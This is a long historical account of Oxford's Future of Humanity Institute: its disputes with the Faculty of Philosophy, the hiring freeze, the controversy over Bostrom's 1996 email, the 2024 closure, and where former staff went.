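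Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at FHI for only about four years, so he did not see the worst of the dispute from the inside. He also thought the two sides were probably too entrenched by then for friendly meetings to help. Carrick Flynn, another former administrator, apparently disagreed with him. But one sceptical reader, who had at first attacked his account, became more sympathetic to it after talking privately to other people from FHI.

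Sandberg also concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, and that it made "serious missteps" several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He advises anyone starting a similar institute to find friendly local "translators and bridgebuilders". Ó hÉigeartaigh had been one before he left to help start Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

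### Growth

By the late 2010s there was much more to administer. FHI grew to about 40 staff, and Ough says most were not philosophers. Sandberg reprints an October 2019 floor plan of Littlegate House that shows the offices at their most crowded.

Ough also writes that FHI had grown larger than the Faculty that housed it, but by the Faculty's own count, FHI had 34 staff and the Faculty had more than 150 philosophers, including a core of 55 professors and associate professors. These figures come from the University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, part of its philosophy submission to the Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that grades university research and influences how much public money each university receives.

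Ough's claim would be closer to the truth for all the research centres together. The Faculty's four centres, including the Institute for Ethics in AI, which opened in September 2020, had 73 staff, more than the Faculty's core, and FHI employed nearly half of them. FHI's research income over the assessment period was £8.2 million, equivalent to about 30% of the whole Faculty's external research funding. It had also awarded 16 doctoral scholarships in two years, about as many as the Faculty was funding from internal sources. Many of FHI's scholarships went to students in other departments.

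Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other academics would cite, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Bowerman's contrast is a little too simple, because the national assessment exercise also rewards research that has effects outside universities. For that part, the University of Oxford submitted a case study about *Superintelligence*. The case study reported sales of more than 250,000 copies and credited the book and FHI's work with changes in AI policy. The Faculty needed only eight case studies and had drafted eleven, so it did not have to include this one. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. They evidently had enough regard for its work to put it forward for assessment, although they could have valued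 the book's sales without thinking much of its philosophy.

### 308 emails and a SIM card

FHI's favourite example of Oxford bureaucracy was "the Oxford", a unit that one of its administrators defined as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, it took that much work to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, one Oxford is about 26 hours, or more than three working days. The people at the other end presumably wrote many of those emails and spent a similar amount of time on them.

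Staff had more serious complaints about hiring. One of Bostrom's former colleagues told Ough that FHI had once lost a new recruit because the Faculty was slow. Sandberg's complaint that FHI could hardly ever appoint senior people from other disciplines is harder to assess. By the time of its submission, the Faculty had appointed a senior computer scientist to lead technical work at the Institute for Ethics in AI and made a joint appointment with the Department of Computer Science. It could evidently make such appointments for a centre it wanted to build up, but that does not show how it treated FHI's requests.

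Bostrom blamed the Faculty's habits. In the caricature he gave Ough, the Faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy, waits 40 years for that person to retire, and then hires someone else to teach the same subject. This was unfair about the subjects, because since 2014 the Faculty had chosen to build up feminist philosophy, with five permanent appointments, and it was planning posts in Indian and medieval Islamic philosophy. His complaint about the pace was fairer. A faculty has good reason to choose slowly when it may have to live with a bad appointment for decades, but an institute that offers two-year contracts loses a larger share of each contract's value to delay.

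Ough is the only source for the Faculty's complaints, and mostly heard them from people on FHI's side. The Faculty criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of the university's Outlook system and for travelling without risk assessments. One of Ough's sources described an incident they thought typical, in which FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly charges.

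These matters are minor, but the rules have practical purposes. An employer may have to search its staff's email to answer a legal request. Its insurers may want evidence that somebody considered the dangers of a trip, and FHI had skipped its risk assessments. Each lapse probably did the Faculty little harm, but somebody there had to deal with it and would have had less reason to hurry the next time FHI wanted a contract in a week.

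Bostrom did little to repair the relationship. By all the accounts Ough heard, he spent hardly any time dealing with the Faculty. He spent about half of each year with his family in Montreal, and when he was in Oxford he worked from the afternoon into the small hours. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, recalled knocking on his door only seven or eight times in five years. This protected his thinking time, as he intended, but left junior staff to handle disputes that a director might have settled informally.

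### The new chair and the staff exercise

Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse in 2018, when Chris Timpson, a philosopher of physics, became chair of the Faculty Board. The Board decides where to make appointments and has to ensure that the Faculty can support any new activity. Timpson was still chair in 2021, according to the Faculty's magazine, *Oxford Philosophy 2021* (Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, 2021). In the 2022 issue, he wrote that he would hand over to Ursula Coope that autumn. So he chaired the Board when the freeze began and for well over a year afterwards.

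Relations might have worsened in 2018 under any chair, because FHI won its largest grant that year and began both the Research Scholars Programme and its doctoral scholarships, which gave the Faculty many more FHI contracts and payments to process. Timpson declined to comment to Ough, and nobody has published a specific decision of his that would help show whether he or the extra work was responsible.

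Bostrom would not discuss individuals. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when the Faculty was introducing rules and procedures that he thought were meant "to throw sand into the gears".

His staff saw the danger too. In 2019 they drew up a shared online document on existential risks to FHI itself, in which anyone could add a threat and vote others up or down. A participant described it to Ough, who recounts it in a footnote. Many people suggested some version of administrative trouble. Another suggestion, that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents and never influence anyone, received ten votes, compared with fifteen for the most popular. As the participant pointed out, the same appears to have happened to this document.

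In his summary, the veteran gave "the hiring freeze" as an example of the administrative troubles that people listed, although every other source dates the freeze at least a year later. Someone may have predicted it, FHI may already have been under a milder restriction in 2019, or he may have been using a later name for an earlier worry. The document itself would settle this, but it isn't public.

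### When the freeze began

The most useful source for the dates is a former employee who wrote about FHI online as jtm. As a junior member of staff, jtm reported hearing little beyond what colleagues said and an occasional email from the university. But jtm was being hired at the time and so had reason to remember the dates.

| Source | What happened | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | The Faculty froze fundraising and hiring | "Starting in 2020" |
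| Ough | The university froze FHI's hiring | Late 2020 |
| jtm | FHI made jtm a job offer | Late 2020 |
| jtm | The scholars' programme tried to recruit and could not | January 2021 |
| jtm | FHI became unable to hire | Early 2021 |
| jtm | jtm started work | October 2021 |

These dates are consistent if the freeze began in the last weeks of 2020. FHI had planned to interview its third cohort of scholars that October, and jtm's offer presumably also came just before the freeze. The next known attempt to recruit failed in January 2021, which would explain why jtm dates the freeze to early 2021. Sandberg's less precise "2020" also covers the earlier months of that year, when the Faculty was already adding restrictions, if Bostrom remembers correctly.

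Ough writes that the freeze thawed "every now and then on a negotiated basis". The arrival of jtm as a new employee in October 2021 looks like an example, but jtm had held the offer for most of a year, so the university may have been honouring an earlier promise. Nobody seems to have listed the posts that the thaws allowed. The fundraising ban also had gaps, since Open Philanthropy awarded FHI $3.1 million through the university in 2021. It is unclear who made the decision, because Sandberg blames the Faculty, while Ough and jtm write that the university made it.

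A hiring freeze would have shrunk FHI quickly even if nobody had resigned. If 40 people have contracts of two and a half years with evenly spread end dates, 16 contracts run out each year. Sandberg guessed that FHI usually renewed 30% of contracts. If it could still renew that share, it would lose about 11 people a year and have 23 left after 18 months. Some people left sooner. After a few months jtm went part-time, and later left, to work for an organisation with "a more cohesive strategy", and blamed a lack of management and support at FHI. The Faculty did not cause every departure, but because of the freeze FHI could seldom replace the people who left.

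Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed these measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. None of them has produced a document in which the Faculty gives its reasons.

### Was it only the pandemic?

In an online discussion, another commenter offered jtm a more innocent explanation. The commenter said that all of Oxford, including FHI, had paused hiring when COVID struck, as universities often do when money is short. Such a pause may well have happened, and it could have slowed FHI's recruitment in the spring of 2020.

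The pandemic doesn't explain the freeze, which jtm was sure applied to FHI in particular. FHI was still taking applications from scholars in August 2020 and making job offers late that year, months after the pandemic began. The rest of the Faculty also kept hiring. The Global Priorities Institute's job advertisement *Senior Research Fellows in Philosophy* offered two posts starting in September 2021, and the Faculty was recruiting in the philosophy of economics.

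Nor would a shortage of money explain a ban on raising it, least of all at an institute that lived largely on donations.

A shortage of administrators or office space is more plausible. In its University of Oxford submission, the Faculty wrote that good administrative support was "particularly important" while its research centres were growing so fast. It also said that it found space for extra researchers before taking them on. FHI had hired first and then crammed desks into every corner of Littlegate House. But the freeze continued after FHI moved to new offices in 2021, so space can't have been the main problem. Administrative capacity might have been, although FHI could have paid for more administrators if the Faculty had agreed to employ them.

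The Faculty must have finished the submission at about the time the freeze began, since it mentions the opening of a centre in September 2020 and belongs to a 2021 exercise. The Faculty told the assessors that FHI's programme was "taking in 8-10 research scholars per year". It praised FHI's record in raising money and training researchers, and said that over the next five years FHI would build on its links with computer science, international relations and the biosciences. The submission's sections on strategy and staffing do not mention a freeze. Universities have good reason to present themselves well to assessors, so these passages are poor evidence of what the Faculty privately thought of FHI, but they show that it was willing to take credit for a programme that, within months at most, could not recruit.

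### The appeal and the letter

FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for FHI's autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Ough gives no exact date but places this before August 2021. Staff told him that the approach was not well received.

Oxford had reason to listen to Open Philanthropy, which was a major donor to both of the Faculty's longtermist institutes. But by agreeing, the vice-chancellor would have let a donor influence how the university managed its employees, and other donors might then have expected the same. The Faculty also learned from the approach that FHI was complaining about it to both its funder and its superiors. Neither Open Philanthropy nor the university has published what they said to each other, so it isn't known how much autonomy FHI wanted or whether Oxford offered any.

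In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in a letter to Bostrom that he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. The letter is not public, but he showed it to Ough, who found its tone gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership. He also wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relations with the university.

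jtm quotes a phrase from what must be the same letter, though without naming its author. The letter blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise money on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty". Out of context, that could be a complaint about either side. Together with Ough's summary, it suggests that Cotton-Barratt thought a better-run FHI could have avoided at least some of the trouble. He had led one of FHI's largest programmes and was writing while the dispute was going on, which makes his letter better evidence than most of what people have said since the closure.

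The letter then reached the Faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Cotton-Barratt did not send it there, and Ough does not say who did. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and a product of an effective altruist culture in which people share nearly everything. He reckoned it "set us back administratively by about a year".

Bostrom may be right about the damage. Anyone in the Faculty who already thought FHI was badly managed could now cite one of its most senior people. But the estimate implies that relations had been improving before August 2021, and there is little sign of that. Bostrom objected to the letter's circulation, and does not seem to have told Ough that its criticisms were wrong. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had written the letter hoping to help FHI become "the best version of itself".

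### Trajan House

FHI left Littlegate House during the pandemic and in 2021 moved into Trajan House, a converted school on Mill Street. The building overlooked a graveyard, and Bostrom called it Corpsewatch Manor. The other tenants included the Centre for Effective Altruism, similar charities and the Global Priorities Institute.

The move suited FHI's research, since many of the people its researchers most wanted to talk to now ate in the same lunch room, but it was worse for relations with the Faculty. FHI no longer shared a building with the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the part of the Faculty that had always been friendliest to it. A former employee of the organisations that were now its neighbours said the Faculty had never much liked them, and told Ough that the university had a "weird beef" with effective altruism, which seemed to come from personal grudges. This was one outsider's impression,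 and the Faculty continued to support the Global Priorities Institute in the same building.

The new offices were not much bigger than the old ones, and boxes sat unopened in them for months. FHI's staff found that university regulations barred them from using the building's nap room, though the charities' staff could sleep there. Sandberg included a picture of "the nap room saga" in his final report.

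### The review of 2022

In early 2022 the Faculty carried out a formal review of FHI. The main source for this is jtm, who never heard the outcome. The commenter who blamed the pandemic suggested that the university was probably reviewing all its departments. jtm was confident that the review covered only FHI, because colleagues had said so and an email from the Faculty to FHI's staff gave the same impression.

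The Faculty does not seem to have published or acknowledged the review. It is not known who carried it out, what questions they asked, whom they interviewed, or whether they recommended reforming FHI, moving it or closing it. The minutes of the Faculty Board could show when the freeze began, who proposed it and what FHI would have had to do to end it, but they do not appear to be public either. The Faculty later listed a vice-chair of the Board for research centres among its officers for about 2023–24. It may have created that post because its centres had become too much for one chair to oversee, because of the review, or for an unrelated reason.

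Even without those papers, it is clear that the review did not restore FHI's freedom to hire. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had left FHI long before, was still working with Oxford that year to find a solution. Singh, whose working days had sometimes lasted 22 hours, left in June, and the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on secondment. During 2022 FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

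## The 1996 email, the suspension and the closure

Tanya Singh's part-time replacement covered only a fraction of her hours, and by the autumn of 2022 FHI was holding fewer and fewer seminars. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it felt as if the institute "was dying a slow death". The mood in Trajan House had still been cheerful for most of that summer because a new donor had appeared.

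### The donor who failed

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion (Fortune, 2022). In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund*, it planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Even the lower figure was about five times what Open Philanthropy had given FHI in total.

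FHI's staff knew the people who ran the Fund. Nick Beckstead, a trustee of FHI's fundraising charity, helped to run it with a small team that included William MacAskill and Avital Balwit, a former FHI researcher. Ough writes that every other person in Trajan House seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

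No public record shows that FHI received or was promised anything. In July 2022, five months after the Fund opened, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on FHI listed only Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors. Because of the fundraising freeze, FHI would have needed permission to accept a gift through the university. Money could have gone to its outside charity instead. According to the Charity Commission, that charity's overdue accounts include those for the year in which FTX was giving.

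FTX collapsed in November 2022, though Ough dates it to October. The EA Forum records that the Fund shut down that month, and Fortune reported on 14 November that recipients were rushing to replace lost grants. As far as anyone knows, FHI had no grant from the Fund, but it lost a likely donor and some of its reputation, since Bankman-Fried's fraud embarrassed people connected with effective altruism. Within the Faculty, the Global Priorities Institute was closer to him than FHI was, because MacAskill worked there.

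### The email and the apology

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, joined a discussion of offensive ways of talking on the Extropians' mailing list. He wrote that he liked to state things with complete objectivity, however repugnant they sounded. As an example he wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, adding that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He explained that, from what he had read, black people probably had a lower average IQ, though he might be wrong about the facts. He also said that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out with a racial slur. His point was about tactics, and he warned that such bluntness could lead to "some personal damage" outside the list, according to *Philosophy don apologises for racist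 email* in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest critics, came across the email in 2022. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes contacting everyone in the old discussion, one of whom confirmed that the email was real. Torres also asked Sandberg, who thought it was probably authentic and apparently then warned Bostrom. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, which Sandberg circulated on Twitter. (Ough writes that Torres found the email after seventeen years, but it was about 26.)

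In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity, and he listed charities he had supported to fight this. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and that he would leave the question to others. In a long paragraph on eugenics, he rejected it "as the term is commonly understood" but supported wide parental choice over genetic screening of embryos.

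Many readers found the apology inadequate. Bostrom began by complaining that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material and might use it in a smear campaign. He also reprinted the slur in full. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* thought he seemed more concerned with damage control than with the people he was apologising to. Another could not tell whether he thought the email was wrong or only bad publicity.

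The strongest objection concerns the factual claim. Bostrom said that the email did not represent his views "then or now", although in 1996 he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. He never said which part he had not believed. Torres pointed out that there is no evidence for genetic differences in intelligence between racial groups and thought Bostrom should have said so. Bostrom's plea of ignorance was also a little odd, because in 2014 he and Carl Shulman published a paper on selecting embryos for intelligence. Someone who had studied the genetics of intelligence could have been expected to know something about the evidence, even though choosing among one couple's embryos requires no opinion about racial groups.

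Sandberg defended his friend, saying that the email did not reflect the man he had known for 25 years. He added that it had become more offensive as the culture changed. This annoyed people who remembered the 1990s, who replied that it would have been shocking then too. Another defence came from a Black reader of *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, whose opinion of Bostrom rose slightly because Bostrom had not pretended to hold more acceptable views than he did. But this reader, much like the critics, interpreted the apology as a refusal to entirely give up the old claim.

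### Is longtermism a form of eugenics?

Torres had already been writing about longtermism and eugenics, and says the email was originally only background to the argument. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. In the 20th century, governments pursued it by force. California, for example, sterilised about 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979. Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called it eugenics under another name.

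The best evidence for the charge is in published work. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". The word "dysgenic" comes from the eugenics movement. In 2017 he and Sandberg again wrote that IQ and fertility were negatively correlated in many societies. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the test scores of black and white people. Sandberg and Julian Savulescu had also taken figures linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that Torres regards as scientific racism. Other parts of Torres's case are guilt by association, such as the complaint that MacAskill's book carried praise from a podcaster who had promoted one of *The Bell Curve*'s authors.

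Gebru and Torres widened the charge in April 2024, the month FHI closed. They argued in a paper that seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, share eugenic roots and promise a utopia built by AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Ough notes that the Guardian's coverage of the closure also revisited effective altruism's scandals.

Bostrom's defenders can point to a paper in which he called racism unacceptable, and to a transhumanist guide, mostly by him, that condemned the coercion and the racial and class prejudice of the old eugenicists. Torres quotes both. In the rest of the 2002 passage, which Torres does not mention, Bostrom said that IQ scores had in fact been rising and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before technology overtakes it. He was listing a danger in order to dismiss it, but the joke about a new species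 was unnecessary.

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, which she wrote at FHI before the email came out, Balwit accused Torres of selective quotation. For example, she pointed to a passage in which Bostrom suggested that people should regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted Balwit's whole article with objections inserted. Torres correctly noted that Balwit was defending her boss, but readers can check Balwit's quotations.

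Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "eugenics". If the word covers any attempt to influence inherited traits, Bostrom supported some eugenics, and so do the many countries that allow parents to screen embryos for disease. The passages Torres quotes do not advocate eugenics in the narrower sense of coercion or a ranking of races. The central argument for longtermism has no premise about race or intelligence.

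The email and the apology are evidence about what Bostrom believed at 23 and what he was willing to say at 49, but they have no bearing on whether Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the natural extinction rate correctly or whether Brauner and colleagues correctly measured the effect of closing schools. The charge is more relevant to FHI's writing on human enhancement, where a careless citation about IQ could do harm and critics have reason to check the sources. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about Bostrom's definition of existential risk is more precise than Torres's, because anyone who uses that definition has already taken a position on what kinds of people ought to exist.

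### Seven months without a director

The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated him. Both criticised his views publicly before the investigation had a result. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the university condemned his views "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty Board announced that it did not moderate its members' opinions but rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language" he had used. The Board said he had expressed those views in the apology as well as the email. Its chair sent the statement to every philosophy student with advice on where to find support. One Black student told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

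Ough reports that the university barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues or doing any FHI work during the suspension. When his staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university refused to discuss it with them because such questions were for the director, whom they could not ask. A former colleague told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", contrary to his reputation, so he presumably kept to the ban. The investigation ended seven months after the apology, a period about a quarter as long as a typical FHI contract.

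On 10 August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work. These findings are public because Bostrom added an extract from the decision to his apology, with at least one passage left out. In the extract, the university also praised him for a "journey of deep and meaningful reflection". Oxford has not released the full decision, and the extract does not show whether it found any breach of its rules or attached conditions to his return. The university was judging his sincerity and character, so readers could accept its conclusions and still think the apology was badly reasoned.

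### Four ways out

In FHI's last years, its senior staff looked for an arrangement that would keep the institute open. Ough lists four ideas but says little about why most of them failed.

Under the first, Bostrom would have directed the research and handed management to a chief executive. This was a sensible response to what Cotton-Barratt had complained about in 2021. Sandberg also concedes that FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure with a better one as it grew. The idea might have worked five years earlier, but by this point FHI could hardly make any new appointments, and a chief executive would still have needed the Faculty's agreement to hire anyone else.

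Staff also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves and employ their own people. Joining one could have let FHI leave the Faculty while staying at Oxford. Ough does not name a college or say whether any made an offer. Any college that accepted FHI would have been responsible for an institute with short contracts, one dominant donor and, from January 2023, a director in the news for racism.

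FHI held talks with the university's physicists about moving to their department. Some of its work would have suited that department, such as Armstrong and Sandberg's paper on how a civilisation might spread between galaxies, but most of the research on AI and ethics would not. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the plan. They have published no evidence for this, and the physicists may have decided against it themselves.

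The last option was to leave Oxford, as GovAI had. Staff were reluctant to give up the university's name, and after November 2022 they could no longer hope that Bankman-Fried would pay for the move. Open Philanthropy might have done so, but by then the institute had shrunk.

### The end

According to FHI's closing statement, the Faculty decided in late 2023, a few months after Bostrom's return, not to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff. This made FHI's closure certain but did not set a date for it. Bostrom told Ough he had imagined the Faculty would let FHI "bleed out", presumably as one contract after another expired.

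In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House to tell him that FHI was closing and that he would need to return his computer. Hammond was not surprised to hear it that way. He and his colleagues left the building, and the university forbade the other tenants to use the empty room. Bostrom was in a chalet in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the news was a relief and that he went back to work after hearing it.

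Ord organised a wake at the Holly Bush, an Oxford pub, where he gave the eulogy and said that FHI had far outlasted its first grant. He then put the closing statement on FHI's website. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

Two days later Oxford gave its own account to Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, which printed it in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). The university said it had "taken the difficult decision" to close a research centre in the Faculty and expected others at Oxford to continue the researchers' work. It thanked the researchers but gave no reason for the closure. In the version it sent to Ough, the university left out the thanks and did not call the decision difficult. It said that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had closed FHI after doing so. Ough describes this version as the statement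 Oxford released at the time of the closure, so both may date from the same week.

Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it had not. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom. His account is compatible with both public statements, since a review of research structures could well conclude that one of them takes too much managing, but Oxford has never given that reason publicly. The reason is slightly strange, given how many staff FHI had lost. But FHI had once supplied most of its own administrators, and since Singh's departure the Faculty had been lending it one.

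## Where the people and projects went

At FHI's wake, Ord told his colleagues that the institute's death had been "over-determined" but that its offspring were alive and well. According to Ough, he added that perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation FHI had been, and that perhaps this was all right. Sandberg compared FHI to a greenhouse because its staff would find a neglected topic, show that people could make progress on it, attract others to it and then let it go.

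The table shows where nine former staff were working in 2025 or 2026. Some of them had left before the closure.

| Person | Where | Kind of organisation | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Non-profit | 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | University | 2026 |
| Fin Moorhouse | Forethought, Oxford | Non-profit | 2026 |
| Anders Sandberg | Institute for Futures Studies, Stockholm | Research institute | 2026 |
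| Stuart Armstrong | An AI safety start-up he co-founded | Company | 2025 |
| Eric Drexler | Research on AI governance and strategy | Not known | 2025 |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI, Berkeley | Non-profit | 2025 |
| Lewis Hammond | Cooperative AI Foundation | Charity | 2025 |
| Robert Long | Eleos AI Research | Non-profit | 2025 |

Ord, FHI's best-known researcher after Bostrom, is the only one of the nine known to have his main post at a university. He stayed at Oxford, moving from the Faculty to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which is named after FHI's first funder. The initiative's *Dr Toby Ord* page lists him as a senior researcher, and he still held that post when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July. Ough says he joined Moorhouse at Forethought, but Forethought's *Toby Ord* page lists him as a research affiliate.

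His methods have not changed much either. In a 2025 article he asked whether AI agents have a half-life. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, by the same formula that he and his colleagues had used for human extinction. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes.

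### Bostrom outside the university

Bostrom told Ough that he was "a free man" and had had his fill of academia. He already had a company to go to. Companies House's *Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited* lists Toby Newberry, a former research scholar, as the company's only director and gives his occupation as chief of staff. Newberry became director on 7 August 2023, three days before Oxford told Bostrom the result of its investigation and eight months before it closed FHI. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates his own post as founder and principal researcher from 2024.

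Nobody has publicly explained what the company was for in 2023. A director under suspension would have had good reason to prepare somewhere else to work. The company could also have been a way to move part of FHI out of Oxford, but none of the other senior researchers is known to have joined it.

On his website, Bostrom writes that he is mostly thinking about AI, and that "monitoring the situation" could easily become a full-time occupation. His book *Deep Utopia*, published three weeks before FHI closed, is about what people would do with their lives if superintelligence went well. Ough thought it might be his last book, because books take years and Bostrom considered shorter projects more suitable with AGI so close. Bostrom seems to have changed his mind, since according to *Media resources and contact information* he is working on another, on an undisclosed subject.

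Bostrom's shorter work includes a 2026 working paper, "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence". It is a smaller change than the "striking evolution in his thinking" described in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), which presents the paper as a case for cautious acceleration. The paper's subtitle is "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", and Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that speed matters much more if only existing people count.

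Whether Bostrom now favours haste in developing superintelligence depends on whose lives he is counting. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. If superintelligence would either kill everyone or end nearly all deaths, and only people now alive count, then cutting the risk by one percentage point saves about 82 million lives, roughly as many as are lost in 16 months of waiting. In "Astronomical Waste", which counts future people in full, the same reduction was worth a delay of ten million years.

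Bostrom still does some of the speculative work that was typical of FHI. In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", a working paper from 2024, he suggests that powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos may already have preferences or agreements that amount to a set of norms, and that people building AI ought to take these into account.

### The old colleagues at Forethought

Forethought comes closest to reuniting former FHI staff. It is a non-profit company in Oxford with no affiliation to the university. Private individuals fund it, according to its *About us* page, which listed a team of 14 in late November 2026. Its staff include MacAskill, a senior researcher, and Rose Hadshar, who had managed FHI's scholars. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who resigned from FHI in 2021, published an article with Forethought in November 2026 on using AI to do alignment research.

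Moorhouse's position is less clear. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* page, for an April 2026 event at Harvard, describes him as a research fellow at Forethought. He was not on Forethought's team list in November, but a few weeks earlier he had co-written an article for it about whether the first country to dominate outer space could lock out the others. He may have left the staff and kept writing for Forethought, as Ord does.

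Forethought has taken over much of FHI's thinking about the long-term future. Its technical AI safety work has scattered more widely. Armstrong is chief mathematician of his start-up, which is trying to develop AI that is safe by design, while Evans works at a non-profit. Ough also counts dozens of FHI alumni in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The scattering is probably good for the research, because experiments on large models need engineers and a lot of computing power, and FHI had trouble getting a philosophy faculty to hire even a senior computer scientist.

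### Digital minds

Bostrom had also encouraged his staff to study digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains that might have experiences or interests. If a digital mind can suffer, people may have moral obligations to it. The subject sounded eccentric when FHI began studying it, but Ough writes that people now take it more seriously.

Some difficulties arise even if everyone agrees that a machine matters morally. Democracies give each adult one vote, which works because nobody can produce a million adults overnight. A program could copy itself a million times just before an election, and if every copy has a vote, whoever owns the most computers wins. If the copies share one vote, beings with equal interests have unequal rights, and somebody has to decide when two copies have diverged enough to count as two voters. Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a chapter on sharing the world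 with such minds in 2021, and followed it with "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", a long list of specific claims. Bostrom writes of the subject on his website that "it's becoming urgent to figure out the parameters".

Most of the people continuing this work are in small non-profits. Long's organisation, Eleos, specialises in the welfare of AI systems. Forethought includes the rights of digital minds among the problems it expects superintelligence to raise, and Sandberg's colleagues in Stockholm listed emulated minds among their topics. Ough thinks the world would have taken up the question without FHI, but later. That seems right, because once millions of people were talking to chatbots, some were bound to ask whether the chatbots were conscious.

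### A new lab at Oxford, and a proposal in Berkeley

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about AI that enhances human flourishing. Oxford set up the lab with the Cosmos Institute, an American non-profit. Ough writes that "we can assume" the university designed the lab to replace FHI, with "an entirely new set of staff" and much more reverence for classical philosophy.

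His evidence is the timing, the location and the phrase "big-picture", which FHI often used to describe itself. None of this shows intent. A university can rarely find a partner, choose a director and get a lab through its committees in four months, so people had probably begun planning this one while FHI was still open. They could have done so without thinking about FHI. The Faculty had also had an Institute for Ethics in AI since 2020, so it did not need to replace FHI to keep working on AI. And the lab's stated aim covers only part of what FHI did, so someone who wanted to study pandemics or the natural extinction rate would have no obvious reason to apply.

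Ough's suspicion is easier to understand given that Oxford told Bostrom it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. The Faculty was short of capacity in April but was announcing a new lab by August. However, a new lab may need much less managing than an institute the Faculty had been quarrelling with for years.

The other proposed successor was an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, suggested it soon after the closure and asked who would be interested, but no institute of that name seems to have opened. It would have had some advantages over the original, since Lightcone could have hired whomever it liked and Berkeley already had many people working on AI safety, but it would have lacked a university's name and doctoral students. Most of the people who had made FHI unusual also settled elsewhere within a year or so, several of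 them in Oxford.

### What went missing

Ough thinks none of the existing organisations "can claim to be half as philosophically fecund as FHI was". An academic with links to the Faculty told him it was either amusing or terrifying that paperwork had killed a research team of this kind. Both are impressions, but the successors' publications give some idea of how wide their interests are.

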